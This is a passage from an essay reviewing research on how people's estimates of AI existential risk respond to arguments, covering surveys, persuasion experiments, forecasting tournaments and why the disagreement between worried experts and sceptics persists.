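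Before the event, 93% of this audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so it was not neutral either. The study had no comparison group, one of the researchers gave the talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous survey.

### AI researchers and the wider public

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22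 for each, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

Field found that respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Those who knew concepts such as instrumental convergence were somewhat more worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think catastrophic risks are overstated. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

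In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, five alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. A headline can report that an expert is worried without giving the expert's reasons, so its effect may come from trust in the expert or the newspaper.

Getting people to believe in a danger is different from getting them to act on it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, who campaign on AI risk, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The test did not measure belief, and a person could think extinction quite likely but still find a message about their children more compelling.

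Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans rejected a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only 23.4% of them said they did not believe AI would cause extinction. Many said that other threats were more imminent, an objection that better arguments about misaligned goals would not answer.

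None of these experiments followed up with participants weeks later. The Harvard survey took place on a single evening, and Field lists the lack of long-term measurement as a limitation. The evidence therefore suggests that people's views change slightly on average immediately after they encounter an argument, with larger changes among interested newcomers, but nobody knows how long the changes last.

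### Why the disagreement lasts

People may update correctly on the same evidence and still remain far apart because they started with different probabilities. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise an estimate of 0.1% to about 1%, and an estimate of 25% to about 77%, tripling the gap between them. Different starting points can't fully explain the results of the 2023 project, because the two medians moved in opposite directions. That shouldn't happen if both groups see the same evidence and agree on whether it raises or lowers the probability.

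*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann about when people can disagree. If rational people start with identical probabilities, and their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them, those estimates must be the same. So if people keep disagreeing, at least one of these conditions fails, but the theorem can't be used to tell which.

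The disagreement may also come from how much each group trusts long theoretical arguments. The sceptics in 2023 doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting, while the worried group gave them more weight. A sceptic could find every step plausible and still distrust the conclusion because long arguments about the future have so often failed. A commenter on the Institute's summary suggested instead that worried people rely on theory because they are predicting a break with history and so have no precedent to cite.

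So far, track records don't show whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, questions due in 2030 may show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

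The Institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, which also makes the disagreement look more stubborn than it may be. It found the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. People whom a good argument could easily persuade had probably changed their minds already, or never felt strongly enough to qualify. But this selection can't explain why ordinary Americans in the AI Impacts poll also changed their estimates so little.

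If the arguments fail to persuade because their premises beg the question, doubters who understand them should remain unconvinced but respond to independent evidence for the premises. The sceptics of 2023 could summarise the theoretical arguments and typically found them unpersuasive, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. This fits the explanation, but people who distrust all long arguments would behave the same way. The sceptics' own starting point, that the world usually changes slowly, was no more persuasive to people who expect AI to be an exception.

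Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some undecided readers an argument with evidence for its disputed premise and giving others the same argument without the evidence. If only the version with evidence changed people's minds, the bare argument probably lacked independent support. If both versions were equally persuasive, readers were probably responding to something else, such as the tone or their trust in the writer. If neither persuaded anyone, readers might distrust arguments of this kind, or the evidence might be too weak.
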